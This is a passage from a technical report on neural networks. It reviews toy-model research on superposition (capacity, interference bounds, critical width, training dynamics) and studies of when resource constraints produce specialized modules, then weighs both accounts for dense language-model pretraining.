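Sharing also requires diminishing returns, meaning that extra capacity helps a feature less the more it already has. If returns increase instead, fully representing one feature is better than half-representing two, so every feature ends up with a capacity of 0 or 1.

They solved one case exactly. Their network has to compute a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, with fewer neurons than features, where each neuron squares its input. It therefore tests computation, whereas the model of Elhage and colleagues tests storage. The answer depends on the kurtosis, k, which is the average fourth power of a feature after rescaling it to mean 0 and variance 1. Sparse features have a high kurtosis because they are usually zero and occasionally large. For k above 3, the best allocation is:

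- a dedicated dimension if vᵢ is above λ
- a shared dimension if vᵢ is between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ
- no representation if vᵢ is below 2λ/(k − 1)

Features with a normal distribution have a kurtosis of k = 3, which makes the two thresholds equal, so features cannot share dimensions. If such a feature is active only a tenth of the time, its kurtosis is 30. The lower threshold falls to about 0.07λ, so features can share dimensions even if one is 14 times as important as another.

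Narrowing the layer makes capacity more valuable and raises λ. Some features lose their dedicated dimensions and have to share, while some that were already sharing are no longer represented. The number of features in superposition can therefore rise or fall, depending on how many features are near each threshold.

### Why overlaps shrink as 1/m

The total interference in a layer depends on how much its directions overlap. In a layer of width m, a feature's direction has components along any m perpendicular axes. If the direction has length 1, the squares of these components add up to 1, so they average 1/m. A random direction is equally likely to point any way, so its squared overlap with the feature also averages 1/m. For a width of 1,000, this average is 0.001.

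Careful arrangement can do little better when there are many more features than dimensions. The limit follows from the capacity budget. If n directions all have length 1, their capacities add up to at most m, so the average capacity is at most m/n. Each capacity is 1 divided by a sum of squared overlaps, so the average sum must be at least n/m. Subtracting the 1 that each feature contributes by overlapping with itself, and dividing by the n − 1 other features, gives

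average squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

This is the Welch bound, published by L. Welch in 1974. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, it is 0.0009, only 10% below the average for random directions. As n grows, the bound approaches 1/m.

Guo and colleagues found that when all directions have the same length, trained toy models reach this bound almost exactly. Training can still reduce the harm from interference by changing its distribution. In their wider models, large positive interference, which a ReLU lets through, was rarer than in a normal distribution.

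The 1/m rule concerns a single pair of features. The interference with one feature comes from all the others that are active at the same moment. If Ē features are active on average, the variance of the interference is proportional to Ē/m. Doubling the width halves it, and doubling the number of active features doubles it. The total number of features, n, hardly matters once it is much larger than m. (In a 2025 study of language models, Liu and colleagues use the 1/m rule to explain how loss falls with width.)

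### Below a critical width, features drop out

Guo and colleagues tested whether making a layer narrower always puts more features into each dimension, as it should if a shortage of width simply produced more superposition. They used the model of Elhage and colleagues with equal importance for every feature, and their main experiments had 10,000 features. They trained models of many widths, drawing new data at every training step. Active features had strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2.

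Narrow models represented some features with directions of substantial length and dropped the rest, whose directions had almost zero length. All the features were equally frequent and equally important, so differences between them did not cause the split. As the width grew, the models dropped fewer features, and at a critical width m* they represented every one.

Guo and colleagues explain the transition by comparing two costs. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width. Representing it creates interference, which grows with the number of active features and falls with the width. In very narrow layers interference costs more, so some features are better left out. When many features are active but they are still a small fraction of the total, the critical width is roughly

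m* ≈ Ē ln(n/Ē)

For 10,000 features with 50 active on average, the formula gives about 265 dimensions. In the experiments with these numbers, models at least 350 dimensions wide represented all the features. The formula gives twice the width at which a single feature would add the same loss whether or not the model represented it, because each extra feature also interferes with those already represented.

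| | Below the critical width | Above the critical width |
|---|---|---|
| Features represented | more than m but fewer than n | all n |
| Features per dimension, as m grows | increase | decrease |
| Average loss per feature, approximately | 4Ē/(3n) | 2Ē² ln(n/Ē)/(3mn) |
| Effect of doubling m | small | halves the loss |
| Effect of doubling Ē | doubles the loss | nearly quadruples the loss |

The loss formulas hold at widths far from the critical width. When 50 of 10,000 features are active, the loss is about 0.0067 in a very narrow model, 0.0009 at a width of 1,000 and 0.0004 at a width of 2,000.

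Superposition occurs on both sides of the transition, because even the narrow models represent more features than they have dimensions. But the number of features per dimension is highest near the critical width. Narrowing the example model from 2,000 dimensions to 350 raises this number from 5 to about 29. Narrowing the model much further lowers it again, because the model drops features faster than it loses dimensions.

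In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, by contrast, sparse and equally important features all receive the same capacity, m/n, however narrow the layer is. The difference probably comes from the readout. In the ReLU model, a feature with very little capacity may be too noisy to be worth reading, so its first small amount of capacity brings little benefit. Even the choice between sharing dimensions and dropping features therefore depends on details of the toy model.

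Guo and colleagues also tried features with unequal frequencies, which are more like those of real text. The more frequent features took up more dimensions, and the rarest were the last to gain a direction. As a result, the critical width rose, although the loss fell. They tested only moderate differences in frequency and relied on approximations that treat interference as normally distributed. The results of one study they cite, on small models distilled from a language model, fit the predicted pattern, but they did not test language models themselves.

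### Polysemantic neurons in wide layers

Random starting weights can also produce polysemantic neurons, even in layers with a dimension for every feature, as they did in the work of Lecomte and colleagues described earlier.

This could happen in a wide layer where every feature starts with a small random weight to every neuron. Regularization that favours sparse weights pushes them towards zero. Each feature's largest initial weight is the most likely to survive, so chance largely decides which neuron the feature ends up on, and two features sometimes end up on the same one. If their weights have opposite signs, they form an opposite pair and cause no error while only one of them is active. If they are rarely active together, separating them would barely lower the loss, so they may stay together even though other neurons are free.

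Two features can land on the same neuron by chance even when neurons far outnumber features. Suppose 100 features each settle at random on one of 1,000 neurons. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs will share one. On average, the two features' weights on the shared neuron will have opposite signs in half of these pairs. Doubling the number of neurons halves the expected number of pairs that share a neuron but doesn't rule them out.

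Language adds other causes, none of which requires a shortage of width. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) mentions splitting words into fragments, since the same fragment can mean different things in different contexts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate a neuron may share a word form. For example, a neuron that responds to river banks and to savings banks might be detecting the word "bank" rather than mixing two unrelated features.

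### More data at a fixed width

The experiments so far vary the width or the features. The closest counterpart to overtraining would be a toy model of fixed width trained on increasing amounts of data.

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same ReLU model on limited datasets. Their inputs had 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001, and most of their models had a width of only 2. They rescaled every input to the same length, which makes individual examples easier to memorize. They trained each model for 50,000 updates, using the whole dataset for every update.

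With few training examples, the directions of the features looked disordered, but the examples themselves lay at the corners of a regular polygon. The model had stored the examples in superposition, one direction for each, and had learned nothing that would help with new inputs. With thousands of examples, five features formed a pentagon, the model largely ignored the other 9,995, and the directions of the examples looked disordered. At intermediate dataset sizes, neither pattern was clear, and the loss on new data went through double descent.

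Morris and colleagues saw a similar change in language models and linked it to the number of bits the parameters can hold. In the toy model, the change is better explained by how often each feature appears in the data. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment to find what determines the dataset size at which the model switches from storing examples to representing features. If the model switched because it ran out of room for examples, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) should make it switch at a smaller dataset size, but it had no visible effect. When he varied the sparsity, the models switched once each feature had appeared about ten times in the data, though this rule held less exactly in wider models.

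The result suggests that a model must be trained on a feature in several combinations before it can distinguish the feature from the particular examples that contain it. If so, extra text would help mainly with rare features. However, the experiment only partly resembles overtraining. Data per parameter rises in both cases, but an overtrained language model trains on much of its text only once or a few times, whereas the toy model went through the same examples 50,000 times, which encourages memorization.

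Jermyn also found that a model can store examples and features together. When he repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, the model represented that example in its own direction alongside four features, and no longer represented the fifth. Passages that occur many times in a training set could similarly take up capacity in a language model, although a toy model with two dimensions cannot show how much.

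The amount of data affects what the directions represent, but not whether superposition occurs. With both the smallest and the largest datasets, the model represents more items than the layer has dimensions.

### Longer training and the loss floor

Training on new data at every step comes closer to overtraining. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, used this design with 1,024 features whose frequencies fall off as a power of their rank, i^(−a). The network has to multiply each feature by i^(−b). It compresses the features into m dimensions with a fixed random matrix, applies a trainable m × m matrix, and reads the features out through a bias and a ReLU. Superposition in these experiments therefore comes from the setup and not from training.

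For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained a version with 1,024 dimensions and no compression. It learned the features one after another, from most to least frequent. Its loss fell as t^(−(a + 2b − 1)/a), where t is training time. With a = 1.1 and b = 0, this is about t^(−0.09), so ten times as much training lowers the loss by about 19%.

In the compressed versions, the loss in the middle of training fell roughly as 1/t, whatever the values of a and b. Partway through training, the uncompressed network had learned about 400 features and barely started on the others, while the compressed one was learning all 1,024 at once. The random matrix mixes frequent and rare features in every dimension, so the compressed network learns the rare ones alongside the frequent ones instead of after them.

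This speed-up may not come from shared dimensions alone. The uncompressed network has no bias or ReLU, and Chen and colleagues report that the 1/t pattern appears only with both. They can't yet explain the exponent, but its fitted values are still between 0.99 and 1.08 when the compression matrix is trainable.

The advantage of the compressed networks is temporary. Their loss eventually stops falling at a floor that depends on the width, while the loss of the uncompressed network can in principle keep falling to zero. For widths from 32 to 512, the floor was proportional to m^(−1.30), so doubling the width lowered it by a factor of about 2.5. Chen and colleagues describe the loss over a whole run as

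L ≈ c₁t^(−α) + c₂m^(−β) + L₀

where c₁, c₂ and L₀ are constants, α is close to 1 and β is about 1.3. The formula has the same structure as the Chinchilla formula, with training time in place of tokens and width in place of parameters. A model far into training has used up most of the first term and has the second left. On the earlier estimate, Llama 3 8B is in a similar position, with 85% of its reducible loss in the parameter term.

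Once a toy model reaches its loss floor, further training does not pack the features more tightly. Guo and colleagues extended some of their runs from 30,000 to 50,000 steps, and neither the loss nor the arrangement of features changed. If overtrained language models behave the same way, they would have more superposition than larger models because they are narrow, not because they were trained for a long time.

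A toy model can encounter every feature from the start, but a language model trains on text with a long tail of rare names, facts and phrases. With longer training, it can learn more of them, so more features compete for the same width. Based on Guo and colleagues' results, the extra features could lead to denser packing if the layer is wider than its critical width, or to more dropped features if it is narrower. Nobody knows the critical width of a language model, because finding it would require knowing how many features there are and how many are active at once.

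## When a shortage of resources produces specialized modules

Researchers use toy models of superposition to observe how features share one narrow layer. In another line of research, which began in psychology and neuroscience, they train a small network on two tasks to see when it divides its neurons between them. Some of these studies limited the neurons, while others limited the connections or penalized long ones, and these shortages had different effects.

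### Separate units for "what" and "where"

In the primate brain, one visual pathway identifies objects and another locates them. Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, built small networks to test whether this division has a computational advantage. Each input was a 5 × 5 grid showing one of nine patterns in one of nine positions, for a total of 81 images. Each network had 18 hidden units (neurons between input and output), nine outputs for the pattern and nine for the position. In some networks every hidden unit fed all 18 outputs, while in others some hidden units fed only the pattern outputs and the rest fed only the position outputs.

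A hidden unit that serves both tasks receives corrections from both during training, and these can conflict. Dividing the hidden units between the tasks removes the conflict but halves the number of connections to the outputs, from 18 × 18 = 324 to 18 × 9 = 162.

Rueckl and colleagues found that split networks developed more efficient internal representations only when both streams had enough computational resources. O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues (1990), in *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties*, add that the hidden units had to be split in the right proportion. The Rueckl study is most often cited as the origin of this research, but it does not show that scarcity produces modules.

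### Few neurons and the choice of learning rule

When gradient descent, the standard training method, trains a fully connected network on two tasks, both tend to spread over all the hidden units instead of splitting into separate modules. Bullinaria (2001), in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, therefore used simulated evolution to choose the architecture. Each of 200 networks inherited its learning rates and the number of hidden units connected to the "what" outputs, the "where" outputs or both. It then learned the 81 images from random starting weights, and the better learners were more likely to have offspring.

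With 18 hidden units, the result depended on the loss function. When the networks were trained to minimize squared error, as in the original study, evolution removed nearly all the shared units. When they were trained to minimize cross-entropy, as language models are, every hidden unit ended up serving both tasks. The networks trained with cross-entropy also learned better than those trained with squared error.

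The two losses differ in how strongly they correct a confident mistake. Suppose an output has the value o, between 0 and 1, and the correct value is t. The correction to its incoming weights is proportional to

(t − o) × o(1 − o) for squared error

t − o for cross-entropy

If an output is 0.99 and should be 0, the correction is 0.99 under cross-entropy but only about 0.0098 under squared error. Conflicting corrections from two tasks can push an output to such a wrong value, and training with squared error is then slow to undo the mistake. Modules prevent the conflict, so they help more under squared error.

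Bullinaria considered 18 hidden units close to the minimum for the task and repeated the experiments with 36. The cross-entropy networks still evolved without modules. With squared error, whether modules evolved could now depend on the random seed. This looks like evidence that a shortage of neurons favours modules, at least under a poor learning rule.

However, the pattern did not hold up well in the follow-up, *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*. Bullinaria used a different evolutionary procedure there and selected networks by how quickly they learned all 81 images. With 32 hidden units and squared error, purely modular networks evolved, even though they had more neurons than they needed by the earlier standard. Adding a small constant to the o(1 − o) factor, so that it never fell close to zero, made the non-modular design best again. When the mix of the two losses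 could evolve freely, it became almost pure cross-entropy.

The follow-up also varied the number of neurons much more widely. With cross-entropy, non-modular networks evolved at every size from 9 hidden units, the fewest that could do the task, to 1,000. This is the clearest test in this research of whether a shortage of neurons alone produces modules, and the result doesn't support that idea. Splitting a very small network into modules has a disadvantage, since each neuron reserved for one task is unavailable to the other.

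### A limit on connections

A real neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, partly because the wiring takes up space. Bullinaria imitated this by allowing the networks only a fraction f of the possible connections between layers. A network with 72 hidden units could meet the limit by removing connections at random or by having fewer units serve both tasks.

A shared unit has 18 possible connections to the outputs, whereas a dedicated unit has 9. If S of H hidden units are shared and no other connections are missing, the network uses 9H + 9S of its 18H possible connections. Setting this equal to 18fH gives

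S = (2f − 1)H

With 72 hidden units, the formula allows 36 shared units at f = 0.75 and none at f = 0.5. The evolved networks followed this closely, as their number of shared units fell almost linearly until f reached 0.5 and stayed near zero below that. The threshold is at 0.5 mostly because a fully split network uses exactly half of these connections. The more informative result is that evolution eliminated shared units before reducing the connections within each task.

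Bullinaria also tried tasks closer to ordinary classification, in which networks with 200 hidden units had to sort a stream of new examples in two ways at once. Modules evolved for one pair of tasks only when connections were limited, but for another pair they evolved even with full connectivity, because the two tasks interfered with each other more. In every case he tried, modules evolved when fewer than half the connections were available. The proportion in brains is far lower, so he argued that limited connectivity could explain why brains are modular.

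Learning slowed as f fell, so the modular networks learned no faster than networks with plentiful connections. Bullinaria expected evolution to raise connectivity towards 100% if nothing prevented it. Modules were the best way to use a limited number of connections, but having more connections would have been better.

### Costs on wiring

A cap on the number of connections treats them all alike, but in a brain a long connection uses more resources than a short one. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, added a penalty for connections to simulated evolution. Their networks had to judge patterns on the left and right halves of an eight-pixel artificial retina, and could work out each half separately before combining the answers. Networks selected only for performance did not become modular, while those selected for both performance and a low connection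 penalty did.

A limit on connection length leads to modules only if the tasks are in different places. Bullinaria describes a simulation of growing neural connections in which he and Bowers saw no sign of modules until they imposed such a limit and also placed the outputs for the two tasks far enough apart.

Achterberg and colleagues (2023) brought wiring costs into training itself with spatially embedded recurrent networks. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so it can process an input over several time steps. These networks have neurons with fixed positions in space, and training penalizes connections between distant neurons. In a follow-up, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, arranged 100 neurons in a 5 × 5 × 4 box and trained them to minimize

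task loss + γ × wiring penalty

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. For each connection, the penalty was the size of its weight, multiplied by its length and by its communicability, which measures how easily signals can spread between the two neurons along all possible routes. If neighbouring neurons are one unit apart, opposite corners of the box are about 6.4 units apart. A connection between them therefore costs 6.4 times as much as an equally strong one between neighbours with the same communicability. The comparison networks had a penalty on the total size of the weights, regardless of distance.

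In one task, the network saw a goal on a grid, waited, and then had to choose which of two options was closer to it. Sheeran and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on this task with each kind of penalty, gradually increasing γ. In the other task, networks of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as biological neurons do, had to recognize spoken digits in English and German. The researchers trained 100 of these networks with each penalty.

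The statistic Q measures how modular the wiring is by comparing the share of connections that fall inside groups with the share expected by chance. Q rose during training under both kinds of penalty, but on both tasks it ended higher in the spatial networks. The spatial networks also concentrated their weights in short connections. The correlation between a connection's length and its relative strength was −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end.

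The number of neurons was the same throughout, so these results show the effect of penalizing connections, not of a shortage of neurons. They also describe only wiring, and a group of closely connected neurons need not have its own function. Sheeran and colleagues note that earlier spatially embedded networks developed both modular wiring and mixed selectivity, in which single neurons respond to combinations of variables.

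Wiring cost does not fully explain the modules in the nervous system of the small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. *Mesoscopic organization reveals the constraints governing Caenorhabditis elegans nervous system* (Pan, Sinha and Chatterjee, 2009) reports six modules among 282 of the worm's neurons, with a modularity score (Q) of 0.49. At the time, this was the only animal whose entire nervous system researchers had mapped. Randomly rewired versions of the network in which every neuron kept its number of connections had an average Q of 0.26. Neurons in the same module tended to be close together, as one would expect if wiring cost shaped the network, but no module was confined to one region of the body. Wiring cost and efficient communication could not account for the observed structure, either separately or together. Pan and colleagues suspected that the need to process information also shaped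 it.

### Two modules that need to exchange one bit

Many of these studies let evolution or training arrange the wiring. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman of Imperial College London instead fixed the wiring in advance as two separate modules and tested whether training gave the modules different functions.

Each module was a small recurrent network with connections between all its neurons. In the main design, each received an image of a different handwritten digit. If both digits were even or both were odd, the network had to report one of them, and otherwise it had to report the other. A module can identify its own digit alone, but the choice of which digit to report depends on the parity of both. The task is close to ideal for specialization because the modules have to exchange just one bit each, whereas the full identity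 of a digit is about 3.3 bits.

Béna and Goodman varied f, here the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present in each direction. The standard statistic for such a network is

Q = (1 − f) / (2(1 + f))

The formula follows from a simple count. For every connection inside a module, there are f connections between modules, so the share inside is 1/(1 + f). Random wiring would put half of the connections inside, and subtracting 1/2 gives Q. It ranges from 0 for full cross-connection to 0.5 for complete separation. For modules of 25 neurons, the size used in the published version of 2025, this gives:

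| Cross-connections present | Number in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 625 | 0 |
| 11% | 69 | 0.40 |
| 1% | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.16% | 1 | 0.498 |

Network researchers would regard a network with a Q above 0.4 as highly modular. But with 69 connections in each direction, the modules can exchange far more than one bit.

The study measured specialization in three ways:

- **Probing:** train a separate small network to identify each digit from the activity of one module alone.
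- **Ablation:** train a readout to identify the digits from both modules together, then silence one module and see which digit the readout can no longer identify.
- **Correlation:** hold one digit fixed, vary the other, and measure how similar a module's activity remains.

Each method gives a module a score for each digit, from 0 (no better than chance or the baseline) to 1. Suppose a probe identifies a module's own digit 90% of the time and the other digit 40% of the time. Chance is 10%, so the scores are 0.89 and 0.33, and the module's specialization is the difference, 0.56. If the other module shows the reverse pattern, the specialization of the whole network is also 0.56. It is 0 if each module represents both digits equally well.

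The main result was that all three methods found only weak specialization even with Q above 0.4, and it rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. The first version of the study, from 2021, had reached a similar conclusion with modules of 100 neurons. In those networks, specialization rose clearly on two of the three measures only when fewer than about 1% of the possible cross-connections remained, which is still about 100 connections in each direction.

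A plausible reason is that training does not reward keeping information inside a module. The loss depends only on the final answer, so a module can send the other more than the necessary bit without increasing the loss, provided the connections exist. Accuracy also rose with the number of cross-connections, so, as in Bullinaria's simulations, the more separated networks did not perform better.

Béna and Goodman conclude that engineers who want specialized parts may not get them by separating the wiring, and that neuroscientists who find groups of densely connected neurons should not assume that each group has its own function. They add that Q may not be the best measure of structural modularity. Their methods also compare only the two modules they built, so a module that processed the two digits in separate subsets of its neurons would appear unspecialized, as would a network whose specialized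 neurons were spread across both modules.

### Module size, shared inputs and correlated digits

Béna and Goodman then varied the number of neurons in each module, the number of cross-connections and the correlation between the two digits. Reducing the neurons or cross-connections towards their minimum made the modules specialize, but which reduction mattered more depended on the inputs.

When each module received its own digit, specialization depended mainly on the number of connections between the modules. The separate inputs already gave the modules different starting points, and only information from the other module could reduce that difference. When both modules received both digits, the number of neurons mattered most. A large module could identify both digits by itself, so the modules did not need to specialize. They began to do so around the size at which one module could no longer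 handle both digits, although the effect was smaller than with separate inputs.

The shared-input design is the best evidence in this research that a shortage of neurons can lead to specialization. Bullinaria's cross-entropy networks also had shared inputs, yet they didn't split into modules even with only 9 hidden units. This is probably because his hidden units were not divided into groups, so each could contribute directly to both tasks, and it was efficient to use all of them for both. In Béna and Goodman's networks, sparse connections already divided the neurons into two groups. When neither group could do all the work alone, dividing it by digit required little communication between the groups.

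Specialization also depended on the output stage. It was stronger when both modules fed a shared readout than when each had its own and the more confident one gave the answer. With separate readouts, one module often took over the decisions, so it had to know both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that having one module decide while the other supplies context is also a kind of specialization, but their measures do not detect it. Placing a five-neuron bottleneck before the readout increased specialization, perhaps because it left less of the work to the output layer.

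Specialization also required inputs that the network could usefully process separately. Specialization disappeared as Béna and Goodman increased the probability that the two digits were the same, since a module could then predict the other digit from its own. It was stronger when they replaced the digits with letters and drew each module's letters from a different set. Learning to recognize one set of letters helps less with recognizing the other, and handling both takes more capacity.

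### Specialization during a single input

The scores so far measure a module's specialization at a single time step, but the networks processed each input over several steps. Béna and Goodman measured specialization at every step in networks with separate inputs and a shared readout.

When the images were fixed, specialization in networks with many cross-connections dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed level. All the information was available from the start, so one exchange was probably enough. When the images contained noise that changed at every step, each step brought new information, and specialization in these networks kept falling.

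In another experiment, the digits appeared at random times out of pure noise. When only one digit was visible, both modules began to represent it, even the one that normally handled the other digit. Once both digits had appeared, each module at first mainly represented its own digit, but the difference between the modules then faded. These changes happened faster in networks with more cross-connections.

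The same module can therefore look specialized or mixed depending on when an experimenter measures it. Béna and Goodman conclude that a fixed label for each module is probably too simple even for their toy network, and more so for a brain.

### Conditions for specialization

"Resource constraint" covers several different shortages in these studies:

| Study | Scarce or costly resource | Result |
|---|---|---|
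| Rueckl and colleagues | None; separation needed enough units in both streams | Split networks did better in some cases |
| Bullinaria, 2001, squared error | Hidden units (18 or 36) | Modules with 18, erratic results with 36 |
| Bullinaria, later paper, cross-entropy | Hidden units (9 to 1,000) | No modules at any size |
| Bullinaria, later paper, limited wiring | Connections between layers | Modules when fewer than half were available |
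| Clune and colleagues | Connections, through a cost in selection | More modular wiring |
| Sheeran and colleagues | Long connections and easy communication, through a penalty in training | More modular wiring |
| Béna and Goodman, separate inputs | Connections between modules | Specialized functions only when very few remained |
| Béna and Goodman, shared inputs | Neurons in each module | Weaker specialization, once one module could not do both tasks |

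The most widely supported condition for specialized modules is a task with separable parts, such as recognizing a pattern ("what") and locating it ("where"), or identifying two independent digits. But separable parts are not enough. *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* shows this for fully connected networks trained with cross-entropy on the "what" and "where" tasks. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* found the same in recurrent networks that had to remember two independent items. These networks developed neurons with mixed responses unless training also penalized mutual information between two groups of neurons, which measures how much one group's activity reveals about the other's.

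That penalty acts directly on what the groups share, whereas a cap on connections or a penalty on their length acts on the connections that carry it. This helps explain why moderately separated wiring had so little effect in Béna and Goodman's experiments. A few dozen unrestricted connections can carry all the information two small modules need to duplicate each other's work. Specialization requires a limit on communication that is tight relative to the information the modules would otherwise exchange, and a high Q does not guarantee such a limit.

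The evidence that a shortage of neurons produces specialized modules is weaker and depends more on the setup. The shortage led to specialization in networks whose neurons already formed two groups with few connections between them, and under squared error it may have made modules more likely to evolve. It did not produce modules in an undivided layer with an efficient learning rule. None of these experiments tested the total number of parameters as a separate variable. Removing neurons and removing connections both reduce that total, but on the "what" and "where" tasks with cross-entropy learning, Bullinaria's networks became modular only when he removed connections.

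## Why the two accounts predict different outcomes

Toy models of superposition and experiments on modules gave different results partly because they limited different resources. Narrow layers made features share dimensions, while scarce connections made groups of neurons specialize in different parts of the task. Each account also makes assumptions about the data and training that may not hold for a language model.

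### The premises of each argument

The argument for sharing has five premises:

- The network has a use for more features than it has dimensions.
- Only a few features are active at once.
- Later layers can suppress small amounts of interference.
- Connections are free, so every neuron can read every dimension.
- Training finds the arrangement with the lower loss.

If they all hold, features with unrelated functions will end up with overlapping directions.

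The argument for separation has three:

- The task has parts that the network can solve separately.
- Communication between parts of the network is costly or narrow.
- Performing several functions in the same neurons makes the network worse at them.

If these hold, each function will end up in its own part of the network.

The obvious test case is ordinary dense pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns to predict text. A dense model uses all its weights on every token, unlike a mixture of experts. Training minimizes the cross-entropy of the next token, usually with weight decay. It doesn't penalize long connections between neurons more than short ones, and the neurons in a layer have no positions from which to measure distance.

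### Sharing in dense pretraining

A language model has a use for more features than it has dimensions. The largest GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 1,600. Token identities alone amount to about 31 features per dimension, before counting any for grammar or facts.

It is harder to judge whether few enough features are active at once. Each position in a text holds one token, but its activation vector may also encode the language, the subject, the grammatical role and other features. Shi and colleagues review a result by Garg and colleagues showing that the width must grow almost as fast as k² for one linear readout to recover every possible combination of k active features to within a fixed error. A decoder that searches for a sparse set of features to explain the activation needs a width roughly proportional to k. Going from 10 to 50 active features would therefore take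 about 25 times the width with the linear readout but only 5 times with the search, ignoring logarithmic factors. These guarantees cover the worst combinations, whereas a language model only has to do well on typical text.

A linear readout is not enough to suppress interference. For 10,000 uncorrelated features of equal variance in 1,000 dimensions, the bounds in Shi and colleagues' survey imply that even the best linear readout leaves 90% of the variance unexplained, however sparse the features are. Transformers have nonlinear parts that can remove small errors, including the activation function in each feed-forward neuron and the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and makes low scores almost irrelevant. But attention blocks copy information between positions linearly, so they can copy the interference too.

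In a dense model, every feed-forward neuron has a weight for every entry of the residual stream. On ordinary hardware, a weight of zero takes as much memory and time as any other, so using fewer connections saves neither.

Training may not always find the arrangement with the lowest loss. For example, Lecomte and colleagues found features that shared neurons only because of their starting weights. But imperfect training doesn't support the case for modules, because gradient descent tends not to find modules even when the tasks are separable.

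### Separation in dense pretraining

Language divides only partly into separate domains. French prose and program code have different vocabularies and rules, but French and English articles about Paris draw on many of the same facts.

Training on separable tasks is not enough to make a network modular. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports experiments on modular tasks with several kinds of noise in the neurons. Without noise, or with noise of constant strength, the networks learned non-modular solutions. Modular wiring emerged when the noise grew with a neuron's activity. Such noise makes strong connections from very active neurons harmful, so it acts as a penalty on connections.

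A dense transformer has no comparable barrier between its parts. Its residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons, but every block reads the whole stream, so the stream doesn't cut one group of neurons off from another. A barrier would have to be severe to produce strong specialization, since Béna and Goodman (2021, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*) found it only when very few connections remained between the modules.

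Networks can separate into modules when training penalizes connections. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes networks trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, with a penalty on long connections. In two tasks that involved avoiding obstacles, the modules became fully independent once the penalty was high enough. In a task about reaching a key, both navigation modules kept using the identity of the target key at every penalty level, because the task could not be solved without it. By comparison, in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), the modularity score of multitask networks rose only modestly when they were trained with no penalty on their weights.

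Mixing functions may also do little harm under cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. With this loss, Bullinaria's networks learned the "what" and "where" tasks better when all their hidden units served both. Texts on different subjects could still push the same weights of a language model in conflicting directions, but his simulations suggest that this conflict does not necessarily produce modules.

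### Weight decay as a price on connections

Weight decay is the part of ordinary pretraining most likely to discourage connections. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

Weight decay penalizes the square of each weight, which makes it a poor way to limit the number of connections. Suppose a neuron needs a signal of strength 1, and four other neurons carry that signal. One connection with a weight of 1 has a penalty of 1² = 1, while four connections with weights of 0.25 have a total penalty of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Spreading the signal over more connections therefore reduces the penalty. The lasso, or L1 penalty, uses the absolute size of the weights instead, so the penalty is 1 in both cases. It can also push small weights all the way to zero, which weight decay rarely does. Neither penalty depends on the distance between neurons.

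*Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) shows that weight decay can favour shared neurons. A ReLU neuron computes the same function if its input weights double and its output weights halve. Among such rescalings, the weight decay penalty is lowest when the input and output weight vectors have equal norms, and it is then proportional to the product of those norms.

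For example, two neurons might have identical input weights of length 1, with one feeding a French output and the other a code output, each with a weight of 1. Their combined penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single neuron with the same input weights can produce the same outputs with output weights (1, 1). These have length √2, so its penalty is about 1.41.

Shenouda and colleagues prove that merging two neurons that serve different outputs lowers the total loss if their input weights are close enough. Neurons that respond to different things don't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't imply that every neuron will serve every function. But the theorem doesn't require the functions to be related. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024), which builds on this work, also finds that training on several tasks together can dramatically change the solution even when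 the tasks are dissimilar.

Networks trained with weight decay can keep variables in separate neurons if activity is penalized too. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) studied networks with more neurons than variables to represent, so neurons were not scarce. Activity could not be negative, and training penalized both the weights and the squared activity. The weight penalty favoured perpendicular directions, but these can still mix variables in each neuron, as in the rotated pair of features described earlier. The activity penalty determined whether the neurons mixed them.

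The argument depends on the constant that each neuron must add to keep its activity from going below zero. Each neuron's penalty is the square of its constant. Suppose two uncorrelated variables both range from −1 to 1. Separate neurons need a constant of 1 each, for a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. A neuron that adds the two variables needs a constant of 2 if both can reach −1 together, for a penalty of 4. But if their sum never falls below −1.2, the constant is only 1.2 and the penalty is 1.44, so mixing the variables gives a lower penalty than separating them.

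Dorrell and colleagues tested this on a version of the "what" and "where" task with 25 hidden neurons. With a ReLU and both penalties, the neurons split into two groups, one for each task. Without these constraints, they responded to a mixture of both. Mixing also returned when the researchers removed enough examples from one corner of the data that the two variables no longer reached their extremes together. Ordinary pretraining uses weight decay but usually no activity penalty, so it lacks the part of the loss that separated the neurons in these experiments.

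### A thought experiment with two subjects

In an example invented for this report, a layer of width m stores n features for each of two subjects, cookery and law. Each text concerns only one subject and has k of that subject's features active at a time, each with a strength of 1. A linear readout estimates each feature.

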